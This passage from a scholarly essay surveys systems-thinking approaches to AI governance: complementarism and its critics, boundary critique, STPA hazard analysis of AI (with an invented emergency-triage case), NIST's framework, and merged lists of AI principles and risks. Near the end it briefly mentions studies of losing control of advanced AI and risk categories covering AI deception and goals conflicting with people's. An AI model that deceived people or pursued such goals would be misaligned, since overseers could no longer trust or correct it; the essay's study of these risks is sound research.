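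Dwivedi and Midgley, in *Festschrift for Mike Jackson*, call the quarrel a "paradigm war" that threatened to split the field. In 1984 Jackson and Paul Keys proposed settling it by using hard methods for problems people agree on and soft methods for problems they don't.

### Three phases and a grid

Flood and Jackson (1991), in *Total systems intervention*, turned the truce into a procedure with three phases:

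1. **Creativity.** The consultant and the client look at the organisation through metaphors, such as a machine, an organism, a brain, a culture or a prison, and pick the one that best brings out its main troubles.
2. **Choice.** They use that metaphor and a grid, the "system of systems methodologies", to select a main method and perhaps some supporting ones.
3. **Implementation.** They apply the methods and make the changes.

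The grid sorts methods by how complicated the system is and by how the people in it get on:

| | Unitary: people agree on goals | Pluralist: people disagree but can compromise | Coercive: power suppresses disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Operational research, systems analysis, systems engineering | Social systems design, strategic assumption surfacing and testing | Critical systems heuristics |
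| **Complex** | Cybernetics, general systems theory, sociotechnical systems, contingency theory | Soft systems methodology, interactive planning | ? |

Hard methods belong in the left column because a calculation helps only people who agree that it answers the right question. Discussion is redundant where everyone agrees, and it ends up supporting whoever is in charge where people are afraid to speak. The question mark, like the gaps in Boulding's levels, shows that something is missing but not what it would look like. Flood and Jackson had no method to offer for a complex system in which powerful people suppress dissent.

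They based their theory on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that all people have a technical interest in prediction and control, a practical interest in understanding one another, and an emancipatory interest in freedom from domination. If hard methods serve the first interest, soft methods the second and critical methods the third, the methods need not compete.

One project often falls into several cells of the grid. In the late 1980s, Midgley and a colleague evaluated a service that taught computer skills to disabled people in London. Everyone agreed that the service should meet its targets, so the evaluators assessed this by counting. But some trainees were unhappy with the teaching and feared discrimination if they said so in public. The evaluators held a workshop without revealing who attended, and raised the complaints in their own reports. Midgley and Rajagopalan observe that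 expert analysis served for both the agreed part and the coercive part, although the grid puts the two at opposite ends.

### Neutral techniques or rival accounts of reality

Two years after the procedure appeared, the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas attacked all of it in *The Road to Emancipation Is Through Organizational Development* (1993). He begins with the grid, which Flood and Jackson sometimes said classifies methods by their assumptions and sometimes said classifies situations. They argued, for example, that soft systems methodology largely wastes time where people already agree, which makes sense only if people in some situations really do agree. Yet they also held that systems exist in people's minds and not necessarily in the world, and Jackson had criticised other researchers for using the grid to match methods to situations.

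A framework can reasonably use one scale for two kinds of thing, as a shoe shop uses the same sizes for shoes and feet. The shop's advice is good if size 40 shoes fit size 40 feet, but the shop can't give this advice and also deny that feet have sizes. If Flood and Jackson accept that people can be right or wrong about a situation, their grid implies that soft methods should do better than hard ones where people disagree, and no better where they agree. Researchers could test this prediction by assigning methods at random to similar projects.

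Tsoukas raises a deeper objection, that complementarism works only if the methods are neutral techniques, when they are also rival accounts of reality. A consultant who models a company as a machine, for example, assumes that somebody is entitled to operate it. The technical interest therefore can't have a separate domain, because any plan for controlling people's work also distributes power among them. Flood and Jackson could not easily deny this, because they had earlier argued that hard systems thinkers misunderstand society, not just that their methods have a limited range.

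Still, people can separate a technique from the philosophy of its inventors. Midgley and Rajagopalan report that many users of system dynamics, the method behind World3, now build models to help a group learn rather than to represent reality. Both uses can share the same equations, but their claims are harder to combine. If a model's curve is only a prompt for discussion, nobody should close a factory because the curve turns down in 2030. Similarly, a firm can audit its hiring software and also meet with rejected applicants. But if the auditors measure merit by test scores, and the applicants say those scores are the source of the prejudice, the firm can do both and still not know whether its software is fair.

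Tsoukas also calls the metaphors circular, because a consultant who thinks of a company as a brain will find problems of communication, and one who thinks of it as a culture will find weak shared values. He cites Popper and asks what the metaphors rule out. In one of Flood's cases, a company in Singapore, they led to a diagnosis of poor communication, little pride in the work and no sense of mission. The remedy was Total Quality Management, a widely used programme to improve products and service. Tsoukas imagines a well-read manager doing much the same without having heard of critical systems thinking, the school to which Flood and Jackson belonged. This is again the comparison with a plain reading list, but it is only a thought experiment, and one dull diagnosis doesn't show that the metaphors never help.

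### What Jackson kept and what he gave up

Jackson had already said in 1990 that the grid should only guide reflection, not serve as a set of rules. A consultant may well have good reasons to depart from it, but if users can overrule it at will, a successful match is not evidence that the grid works. Yet he and Flood also wrote that a method suited to a simple, unitary problem could be used "with every hope of success".

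The grid grew from four cells in 1984 to six in 1987 and nine in 2019, when Jackson added a row for systems that are complicated but not complex. According to Øgland and Evans (2025), in *Critical Systems Intervention*, he also dropped complementarism in his 2019 book and admitted that Tsoukas was right. In *Critical systems practice 2*, Jackson (2021) no longer gave the grid a central place, preferring to choose methods directly from the perspectives people use to explore a problem. The procedure now has four stages: explore, produce, intervene and check.

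His new foundation is pragmatism, which judges ideas by their consequences for action. In *Pragmatism and critical systems thinking*, a 2023 post, he adds that systems thinkers can help pragmatists make philosophy relevant to everyday affairs. In 1991 he had rejected pragmatism, partly because a method may "work" only in the sense that it suits the people in power. Dwivedi and Midgley answer that pragmatism is about how inquiry can support improvement and shouldn't be confused with expediency. Their answer clarifies the term, but someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement.

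Øgland and Evans press this point with Jackson's best-known case, his twelve years as dean of the business school at the University of Hull. Jackson lists emancipation among the things he monitored but gives no figures for it, and they argue that an oppressive dean could claim to have used the same method. Their alternative has a worse fault, because its users must begin by seeing any organisation as an "instrument of domination", however benign its members think it is, and assume that the members don't understand their own situation. If an employee denied being oppressed, the users would treat the denial as evidence that they were right.

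To his credit, Jackson gave up two central parts of his own scheme in print. He also acknowledges, in *Rebooting the systems approach by applying the thinking of Bogdanov* (2023), that the field still lacks agreed philosophical foundations and has become fragmented.

### Opposed views with no scheme above them

Wendy Gregory, whose doctoral work Flood supervised, made a different attempt to deal with incompatible views. Gregory (1992), in *Critical Systems Thinking and Pluralism*, takes over four strategies from earlier work by Jackson and by Michael Reed. In the case of an AI safety researcher who comes across research on discrimination, they would look like this:

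- **Isolationism:** the researcher ignores it and keeps to safety methods.
- **Imperialism:** the researcher treats discrimination as a minor kind of misalignment and borrows whatever leaves the safety view intact.
- **Pragmatism:** the researcher uses any method that seems to help, with no theory of why it does.
- **Pluralism:** in Jackson's version, which is complementarism, the researcher uses a scheme that stands above both fields and assigns each its place.

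Gregory argues that this last strategy becomes imperialism, because whoever draws up the scheme decides what each view is for. Critical systems heuristics, for instance, is a set of questions people can ask about any plan, but Flood and Jackson confined it to one cell of their grid. They said they would keep revising the grid, but Gregory counted one substantial change in eight years.

Her own proposal is "discordant pluralism", in which people put opposed views side by side and let each challenge the others, without a higher theory that reconciles them. She compares the views to the stars in a constellation, which stay apart although an observer sees them together.

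Gregory's main example is abortion. She wants people who would permit it to ask how late in pregnancy and in what circumstances, and people who would forbid it to ask whether there are exceptions. This keeps the two sides talking. But a legislature still has to start from permission or prohibition, and people on either side who reject any compromise will lose something whatever limit it sets. Gregory accepts that there may be no final reconciliation, and that people must listen and then decide for a particular place and time. She also says that people may exclude views they have identified as illegitimate, such as fascism and apartheid. Nearly everyone would agree about those two, but the constellation doesn't supply the standard of legitimacy that harder cases require.

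Hearing each side in its own terms has considerable drawbacks for someone who has to decide. It takes time, which is short for an official who must rule by Friday on whether a firm may sell its hiring software. Afterwards the official has no formula to cite and must tell the losing side that the ruling was a judgement. Another official might decide the next case differently on similar evidence, which makes it hard for firms to plan. But an official who decides this way can state openly what the ruling sacrifices, which a scheme with a place for everything might hide.

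Some systems researchers in Venezuela went further and rejected compromise altogether, because it tends to leave the existing social order in place. Smith and Midgley, in *Accommodation and critique*, reply that endless criticism without compromise prevents action. They concede that compromise without criticism brings only small changes, and want to keep both, despite the tension between them. They offer no rule for when to stop arguing, and there may not be one.

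### Who draws the boundary

Churchman argued that boundary judgements, about what and who belongs in a study, always depend on values. Werner Ulrich built on this idea in 1983 with critical systems heuristics. Its twelve questions cover who benefits from a plan, who controls it, whose expertise it relies on, and who speaks for people it affects but does not involve. People ask each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. Researchers now call this sort of questioning boundary critique. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022) gives a short introduction to the method.

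Midgley and Rajagopalan describe a case from the north of England, where a local service moved people with mental health problems out of police cells and prisons and into treatment. It succeeded with most people who had committed minor offences and responded to medication, but failed with those who had committed serious crimes, those whom drugs did not help, and a few who reoffended to return to prison. The evaluators widened the boundary beyond the service itself, using Ulrich's questions to ask professionals and former prisoners, in separate groups, what would keep people out of unsuitable custody. The groups largely agreed on which services were missing. Agreement on a design doesn't show that the new services would work, but by asking the wider question the evaluators found gaps outside the original service.

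Midgley concludes that boundary critique should come at the start of every project. Flood and Jackson had reserved Ulrich's questions for coercive situations, but a consultant who has heard only from the paying client may not discover that a situation is coercive. Jackson objected in 2000 that giving one approach priority contradicts pluralism. Midgley answers that people still need many other methods once they have examined the boundary.

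Ulrich and Jackson argued over the same issue in 2003. In *Beyond methodology choice*, Ulrich (2003) said it was a misconception to treat critical methods as an alternative to hard and soft ones. An engineer with a purely technical task also needs to ask whom the task serves. Jackson's brief response defended a deeper form of complementarism. Bowen, commenting on the article, took it as an ideal that people can approach by many routes, none of them best. Ulrich has the stronger case on the grid, since every method needs a boundary, including those in the unitary column. His questions aren't sufficient, though, because they help people examine a calculation but can't replace it.

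### Four questions for an AI risk assessment

Suppose that a vendor commissions an assessment of its own hiring software. Four of the questions might get these answers:

| Question | How things are | How a rejected applicant might want them |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Employers, who spend less time reading applications | Applicants too, through fewer wrong rejections |
| Who decides? | The vendor's managers, who judge whether the results are good enough | A regulator that can stop the sale |
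| Who counts as an expert? | Statisticians and engineers | Recruiters and past applicants as well |
| Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | Nobody | An organisation of job seekers |

Two of the answers would change what the assessors measure. If recruiters count as experts, the assessors have a reason to study what recruiters do with the software's recommendations. An organisation representing job seekers might ask about age, which New York's bias audit leaves out but which is at issue in the Workday lawsuit. The assessors could then compare rejection rates by age, though they might find no difference.

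The questions don't determine where the boundary should go. Every assessment leaves something out, and one that tried to include everybody would never end. The questions also have little force if the vendor refuses to discuss them. In that case, Ulrich advises using them to state a rival view in public and so expose the vendor's assumptions as one opinion among others. Midgley and Rajagopalan reply that this works only if the powerful side must answer to somebody, such as a court or a regulator. Otherwise people may have to campaign for a change in the law.

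### A job for every ethical theory

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, November 2026) revives complementarism for AI governance, with ethical theories in place of management methods. It proposes regulating AI systems with a single architecture that favours no theory over the others.

They treat norms as constraints, so an action is either acceptable or not, and values as objectives, which an action can promote to a greater or lesser degree. In a situation *s*, the system chooses the action *a* that makes

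*v*(*s*, *a*) as large as possible, provided that *a* is acceptable in *s*

where *v* measures how well an action promotes the values. Duty-based ethics supplies the constraints, and consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, supplies the objective. Virtue ethics becomes the skill of coordinating several roles, such as parent and teacher. Contractualism, which grounds morality in terms that people could accept, covers the relation between an individual and a group's rules. They sketch parts for discourse ethics and care ethics but leave the formal treatment to later work.

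This is a useful way to describe a design. Two firms may both say they care about fairness. One sets a constraint that interview rates for different groups may never differ by more than 2 percentage points, and the other weighs fairness against speed. If a faster version of the software has a gap of 5 points, the first firm can't use it, while the second can if it saves enough time.

The trouble starts when norms conflict. Suppose that one rule forbids a firm to record applicants' race and another obliges it to report interview rates by race. No acceptable action is left, so the system must override one of the rules. Sileno and Zurek leave the exact procedure open but hold that the balance of values clearly plays a part. One common choice is a weighted sum, here with invented scores out of ten:

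| | Fairness | Privacy | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the rates | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Do not report them | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The firm reports the rates if the weights are equal but withholds them if privacy counts for slightly more. A consequentialist can accept this procedure. Some duty-based philosophers also weigh duties against each other, but others deny that a good enough result can ever justify violating a person's rights. The architecture keeps their constraints but drops that denial, which is why they disagreed with consequentialists.

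So Tsoukas's objection applies, at least in part. The theories fit together as techniques but still conflict as accounts of what makes an action right. Sileno and Zurek anticipate some of this when they call their models simplified by design and say that they do not claim to resolve the debates between the ethical traditions. That is a good defence of the architecture as engineering, but it is harder to reconcile with their remark that the theories emerge "not as competing doctrines, but as complementary architectural components".

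They also take the fit between the parts as initial evidence that the model represents the theories adequately. This is weak evidence, because they chose a simplified definition of each theory with its function in mind. They say even a consequentialist can be redescribed, with some loss, as someone with a duty to choose the best option. A notation this flexible can accommodate almost any view. A better check would be to give the system a set of hard cases and ask committed defenders of each theory whether it treats their principles as they would.

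A firm that uses the architecture cannot leave the debates open either. If the firm resolves conflicts between rules by a weighted sum, somebody has to set the weights before the software screens any applicants.

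## System safety analysis applied to AI

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise when machines, people and organisations act together. Like Flood and Jackson, its practitioners want to deal with technical and human problems in one scheme. But their analyses produce a list of specific things that must not happen, so people can check whether any of them has happened. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, began developing one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in 2004. Some researchers now apply it to AI.

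### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999. Its software was supposed to shut off the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, point out that this signal was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The legs, sensors and software all worked as specified. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, says that the safety assessment relied on methods that look for failures, and that it overlooked the missing requirement.

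Two such methods are still standard. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each component in turn and ask how it could fail and what would follow.

Leveson instead treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, such as "the engines must stay on until the lander is on the ground". A broken part can cause that failure, but so can a missing requirement or a manager who cancels inspections. The theory, called STAMP, comes from control engineering. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and decides what to do next using a "process model", its current picture of the process. The lander's process model wrongly showed that the craft was on the ground.

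A controller can be a thermostat, a pilot or a government regulator, so the same diagram covers technical and organisational causes. Leveson and Thomas write that "no causes are omitted from the STAMP model". Coverage alone is easy to achieve, so STAMP is useful only if people can use it to draw conclusions about a particular system. STPA is a procedure for doing that.

### The four steps in an emergency department

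Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to rank emergency patients. When a patient arrives, a nurse measures their pulse, blood pressure and temperature, then enters the results and symptoms into the software. The software classifies each patient as urgent or routine, and doctors see the urgent patients first. Nurses may override the software.

The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The hospital might list two:

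- A patient dies or suffers lasting harm that earlier treatment would have prevented.
- Patients from one group wait longer than others with the same medical need.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here, one hazard is that a patient in urgent need waits for more than an hour without staff noticing. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that staff must notice such a patient within an hour. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a cause at this stage, such as "the model misjudges a patient", because analysts may then overlook other causes.

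Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls whom and what feedback comes back. In a table, it might look like this:

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set staffing levels and the rules for re-checking patients | Average waiting times and a report on the model's accuracy |
| Nurses | Measure patients, enter results, override the ranking | The screen, and whatever they see of the patients |
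| Software | Put patients in the urgent or the routine group | The measurements that nurses enter |

In the third step, the analysts take each control action and look for the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen. For the software's action of keeping a patient in the urgent group, they might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
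| The controller does not take it | A patient gets worse but stays in the routine group |
| The controller takes it when it should not | A stable patient is in the urgent group, ahead of someone sicker |
| The timing or order is wrong | The software moves a patient to the urgent group an hour too late |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The software moves a patient back to routine after one normal reading |

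Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", though analysts can still miss things, as with Wilber's quadrants. But the analysts must fill in the categories for one command at a time and state the exact circumstances, so each entry gives the hospital something to prevent.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur. For the first row of the table, they would ask why the software's information about the patient might be out of date. One answer follows.

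A woman arrives with mild stomach pain and normal readings, and the software correctly puts her in the routine group. Two hours later she is bleeding internally. Nurses used to take new readings from everyone in the waiting room every hour. But managers saw the software's good accuracy figures and cut a nurse from each shift, and the remaining nurses recheck only urgent patients. Because the woman is in the routine group, nobody takes the new readings that could move her out of it.

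If a patient's condition worsens at a random moment during a four-hour wait to see a doctor, a nurse on hourly rounds will find out after half an hour on average. Without the rounds, she will wait another two hours on average before a doctor sees her.

A standard test of the model would not reveal this hazard, because it would compare the ranking on arrival with what the patient needed on arrival, and here the ranking was right. An ethics checklist might cover whether the software is equally accurate for all groups, whether staff can explain its output and whether a person can overrule it. The hospital could truthfully answer yes to each question, although a nurse who never looks at the woman has no reason to overrule the ranking. Testers could find the problem by following patients until treatment, and an ethicist could find it by asking what nurses had stopped doing. STPA leads analysts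 to investigate both, because they must identify the source of feedback for every decision.

The hospital can then require hourly checks in both groups and have the software flag any patient whose readings are more than an hour old. It can also count missed checks to test a manager's claim that the constraint is being enforced. The flags might themselves cause trouble if nurses learn to dismiss them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that extra controls can make a system more complex and so more dangerous. Leveson answers that controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system, and that redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still.

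I invented this case, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works better than asking an experienced nurse. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a real one. Some American healthcare software selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Black patients spend less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that cost was a bad proxy for illness. An analyst using STPA would have had to ask how the software represented patients, and the answer was by their medical bills. But researchers exposed the flaw in 2019 without STPA, by comparing the software's scores with patients' actual health.

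### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They also say that in some comparisons the analysts did not know an accident had already happened, and only those using STPA found its cause. Those comparisons were well designed because the right answer existed beforehand. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves, and their handbook gives no figures.

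In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran an independent test with 21 students in three groups. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each system. The students had to write safety requirements for the software, with two hours per system.

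| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The figures in the first column add up to 100%, so they appear to be each method's share of everything the students wrote down. If so, they measure how much the students wrote, not the proportion of real dangers they found. The list of requirement types came partly from a book by Leveson, which may have favoured STPA. STPA also took beginners the longest, so its lead over FMEA in the first column falls from 36% to about 10% when measured per minute of work.

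Other comparisons are mixed. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* cites a review of 29 methods for autonomous ships in which STPA met every criterion, though the criteria covered what a method can be used for. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reports a study of automatic car brakes in which STPA and three other methods all had strengths and weaknesses. It also reports several studies whose authors recommend combining STPA with another method.

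STPA's results also depend on who uses it. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) compared it with two other methods based on systems thinking. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate accuracy and reliability, with reliability measured by how well analysts agreed with their own earlier results. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme found that STPA came closest of four methods to a benchmark analysis. However, each method had only one analyst, so the result may reflect differences in the analysts' skill.

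Some older methods have the same weakness. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) notes that earlier research had found low reliability for some of the methods used in healthcare.

Thomas has tried to make STPA more uniform. Users had told him that writing scenarios felt "ad-hoc", so he gave them a fixed pattern to follow. He reports that in every project so far, the new procedure has revealed critical scenarios that earlier teams had missed, and that the results depend less on the analyst. The procedure takes longer to teach, and nobody knows how many critical scenarios it still misses.

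### Applications to AI

In 2023 Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners in the machine learning industry about their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. The researchers concluded that both methods could give structure to work on social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. Kroll and colleagues cite the study as evidence that practitioners struggle to connect controls on single components with hazards in the whole system.

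Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) have since applied the method to doctors who diagnose patients with the help of AI, in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. They listed four losses, five hazards and five constraints, and used the analysis to design a screen for doctors. They explicitly left out poor data and faults in the algorithm to concentrate on how doctors and software interact. That makes the work manageable, but these faults and the interaction are connected, since a doctor's excessive trust does most harm when the algorithm is wrong.

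The first hazard Hagiwara and colleagues list is that the doctor "relies too heavily" on the system, and the matching constraint is that the doctor must not do so. Leveson and Thomas would probably object to both, because they want a hazard to describe the whole system in terms precise enough to check. A constraint that doctors must examine the scan before they see the AI's diagnosis would be easier to enforce. Hagiwara and colleagues do propose one measurable warning sign. Software can explain a diagnosis using several techniques, and if the explanations disagree, the doctor should be careful.

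Engineers also use STPA alongside older methods when they design AI tools. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which covers a tool for people who work with hydrogen, describes STPA as a complement to traditional techniques.

These applications show that people can carry out the analysis on AI. To find out whether the analysis prevents harm, researchers would have to compare the number of patients whose decline nobody noticed at similar hospitals that did and did not use it.

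### The NIST framework and the charge of empty ritual

In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework. It is voluntary. Organisations that adopt it are expected to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems, but it does not prescribe how. Kroll and colleagues say it has quickly become the focal point for industry, government and policymakers.

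They argue that the framework is holistic but leaves almost all the interpretation to its users. The search for risks can then turn into "empty rituals" that make people feel somebody is managing the risk. The hospital, for instance, could appoint a committee, write a page on human oversight and install the ranking software unchanged. It could plausibly claim to have followed the framework, although nobody had noticed that the hourly rounds had stopped.

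NIST has good reasons to be flexible. One document has to serve a hospital, a bank and a company with two employees, and a rule about hourly rounds would be useless to the bank. A detailed rule may also be out of date by the time an agency has agreed on it. A shared vocabulary helps the hospital and its supplier discuss risks. NIST has written a framework in Ostrom's sense, and its users can add more specific methods. The hospital, for instance, could use STPA to do the mapping NIST asks for.

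Prescriptive rules can also have little effect. New York City's law on hiring software specifies what an audit must contain, but the city hardly enforced it. Kroll and colleagues themselves cite the sociological argument that more rigid structures can widen the gap between policy and practice.

Whether anything happens when a check fails matters more. Kroll and colleagues describe large technology companies where engineers and managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. If it exceeds this "error budget", they delay new features. Senior managers can often override the rule, but have to account for doing so afterwards. Similarly, the hospital's managers could agree to switch off the ranking software if nurses miss more than 2% of the hourly checks in a week. NIST's framework allows such a rule but does not require one.

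Kroll and colleagues base their argument on past disasters, but have not measured whether organisations that use the framework have more or fewer accidents. They call for such research and report that NIST is planning a testbed to study AI risks in their social setting. They also recognise that STPA could become a ritual, because the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for safety.

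### Likelihoods and losses

STPA identifies what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random, so they have no fixed failure rate to use in a calculation. Estimates for hardware can also be badly wrong. In one case, which the handbook uses to make a different point, the manufacturer of an aircraft battery had estimated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

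Still, a hospital that can afford only one improvement has to choose between hourly rounds and, for example, a backup power supply. Ranking scenarios by the seriousness of the loss, as Leveson and Thomas suggest, would not settle the choice, because a patient could die in either case. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* explains that teams using FMEA score each failure for likelihood, severity and how easily staff would detect it. These scores are guesses, but the hospital could give them to the scenarios it had found with STPA and correct them as it recorded what happened. Without an estimate of likelihood, it could learn little from a year with no accidents about whether a scenario deserved the money.

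The other limit comes at the first step, when somebody has to decide which losses count. STPA can handle ethical harms as well as physical ones. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, gives loss of fairness and loss of reputation as examples. But STPA does not require analysts to include fairness. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a radiotherapy technique, lists four losses: harm to the patient from treatment; other harm to patients, staff or visitors; damage to equipment; and damage to the department's reputation. One of its twelve hazards is that the technique fails to improve patients' outcomes or quality of life, and the only loss listed for that hazard is damage to the department's reputation. The hazard would have looked more serious if the list had included patients not getting the benefit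 they came for.

In the emergency department, managers may care most about the average wait, while a patients' group may care most about whether people who speak little English wait longer. If the analysts don't list that longer wait as a loss, they have no reason to look for a scenario in which nurses enter vaguer symptoms for those patients. The two concerns may also conflict, because interpreters take time. Boundary critique can help include the patients' group in the analysis, but the hospital still has to decide how much longer everyone else should wait.

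The disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety over which harms to study also appears among people who use system safety analysis. Kroll and colleagues want people to study harms from systems already in use, and they reject the study of disasters from hypothetical future AI as a distraction. Yet *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) use Leveson's method to study how people could lose control of advanced AI. The first notes that every AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a disaster, which is also the lesson of the Mars lander. The second derives a requirement that safeguards keep pace with a model's abilities. STPA would not help a funder choose between these projects and a study of hospital software, because it starts only after somebody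 has named the losses.

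## Merging lists of AI principles and AI risks

Since the mid-2010s, companies, governments and researchers have published dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI, and dozens more of its risks. The lists overlap and often use different words for the same thing, so several teams have tried to merge them. A merged list makes no predictions, so nobody can fault it for being unfalsifiable. But it can hide disagreements, and people may take it as evidence for things nobody measured.

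### Forty-seven principles become five

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleague Josh Cowls published one of the best-known mergers, *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, in 2019. They took six documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report by a committee of the British House of Lords, and found 47 principles in them. They sorted these under five headings:

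- **Beneficence:** AI should benefit people and the planet.
- **Non-maleficence:** AI should not do harm, for example by invading privacy.
- **Autonomy:** people should keep the power to decide, including the power to take back decisions they have handed to machines.
- **Justice:** AI should promote prosperity, preserve solidarity and avoid unfairness.
- **Explicability:** people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

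The first four principles come from medical ethics, and Floridi and Cowls added the fifth. As with Wilber's orienting generalizations, hardly anyone in the field would reject any of them.

The documents agree on a principle of justice but differ on what it requires. The Asilomar principles call for people to share the prosperity AI creates, while the Montreal Declaration calls for AI to help end discrimination. Other passages are about correcting past wrongs. Floridi and Cowls report these differences, but a reader who sees only the five headings will miss them.

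Suppose a firm that can interview 100 people receives 100 applications from each of two groups. Employers used to exclude the second group, so only 40 of its applicants have the required experience, compared with 60 in the first. If justice means treating equally qualified people alike, the firm interviews 60 people from the first group and 40 from the second. If justice means making up for past exclusion, the firm might interview 50 from each. It would then turn away ten qualified people from the first group and interview ten from the second who lack the experience. The firm can't follow both policies, though each satisfies one meaning of justice. And if justice means shared prosperity, neither policy is enough, because the firm might keep all the money it saves by replacing recruiters with software.

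Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found the same problem on a larger scale when they compared 84 documents for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. Two of Floridi and Cowls's five, beneficence and autonomy, appeared in fewer than half. The documents also differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Justice mainly meant preventing bias in some documents and included a right to appeal against a decision in others. Principles could also conflict, as fairness and privacy do over personal data.

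### Agreeing on words to make policy

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, warned against celebrating this consensus in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argued that words such as "fairness" conceal deep political disagreements, which come back when someone has to apply them. He also doubted that principles would work as well for AI as they do in medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long-established professional norms and tested ways of putting principles into practice, and can lose their licence. Few of these conditions hold for AI developers, many of whom work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect.

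The best defence of vague principles is that they let governments act together. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. These governments would probably not have agreed on a definition of fairness, and insisting on one might have left them with no common text. A common text lets officials compare national policies and ask each other what they have done.

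Mittelstadt's objection also applies when somebody writes a binding rule. New York City had to choose a measure for its bias audits of hiring software, and it chose to compare how often the software selects people from each group. But it set no maximum gap, so it left open how large a difference between groups is unfair.

### Building the AI Risk Repository

Lists of risks have gone through a more systematic merger. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to collect the existing general classifications of AI risk and sort their contents into one scheme. The project, run from MIT and the University of Queensland, is still growing, and the team published an updated account in the journal *Patterns* in 2026. They worked in four stages:

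1. **Search.** In April 2024 they searched a large database of academic papers and seven preprint servers. Together with citations and experts' suggestions, this gave them 17,288 records. Software that learned from their choices put the most promising records first, and they stopped after screening 7,945. They kept 43 documents, of which the database search had found only 21.
2. **Extraction.** They copied out every category and subcategory of risk in each document, keeping to its author's wording.
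3. **Coding.** They took an existing scheme and tried to place each risk in one of its categories.
4. **Revision.** When some risks did not fit, they changed the scheme and tried again, through three rounds.

The AI Risk Repository based its categories of harm on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. After coding the first 100 risks, the researchers saw that the taxonomy had no place for many technical failures or for races between developers, so they added a seventh area and several new categories. After coding all 777 risks then in the database, they also split a category that had combined dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception, with the pursuit of goals that conflict with people's own.

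If researchers revise a scheme until everything fits, the fit is not evidence that the categories are good, so documents added later are a fairer test. The team has since added 31 documents, and the scheme has needed only one more category, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. This is some evidence of good coverage, although broad categories can cover everything more easily.

The repository now holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, in 7 domains and 24 categories. The team could not place 219 entries in a domain, because they were too vague or did not describe a risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the nine newest documents include an analysis of 499 reported incidents with generative AI, a study of risks from robots and a risk management framework from Shanghai.

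### Causes and domains

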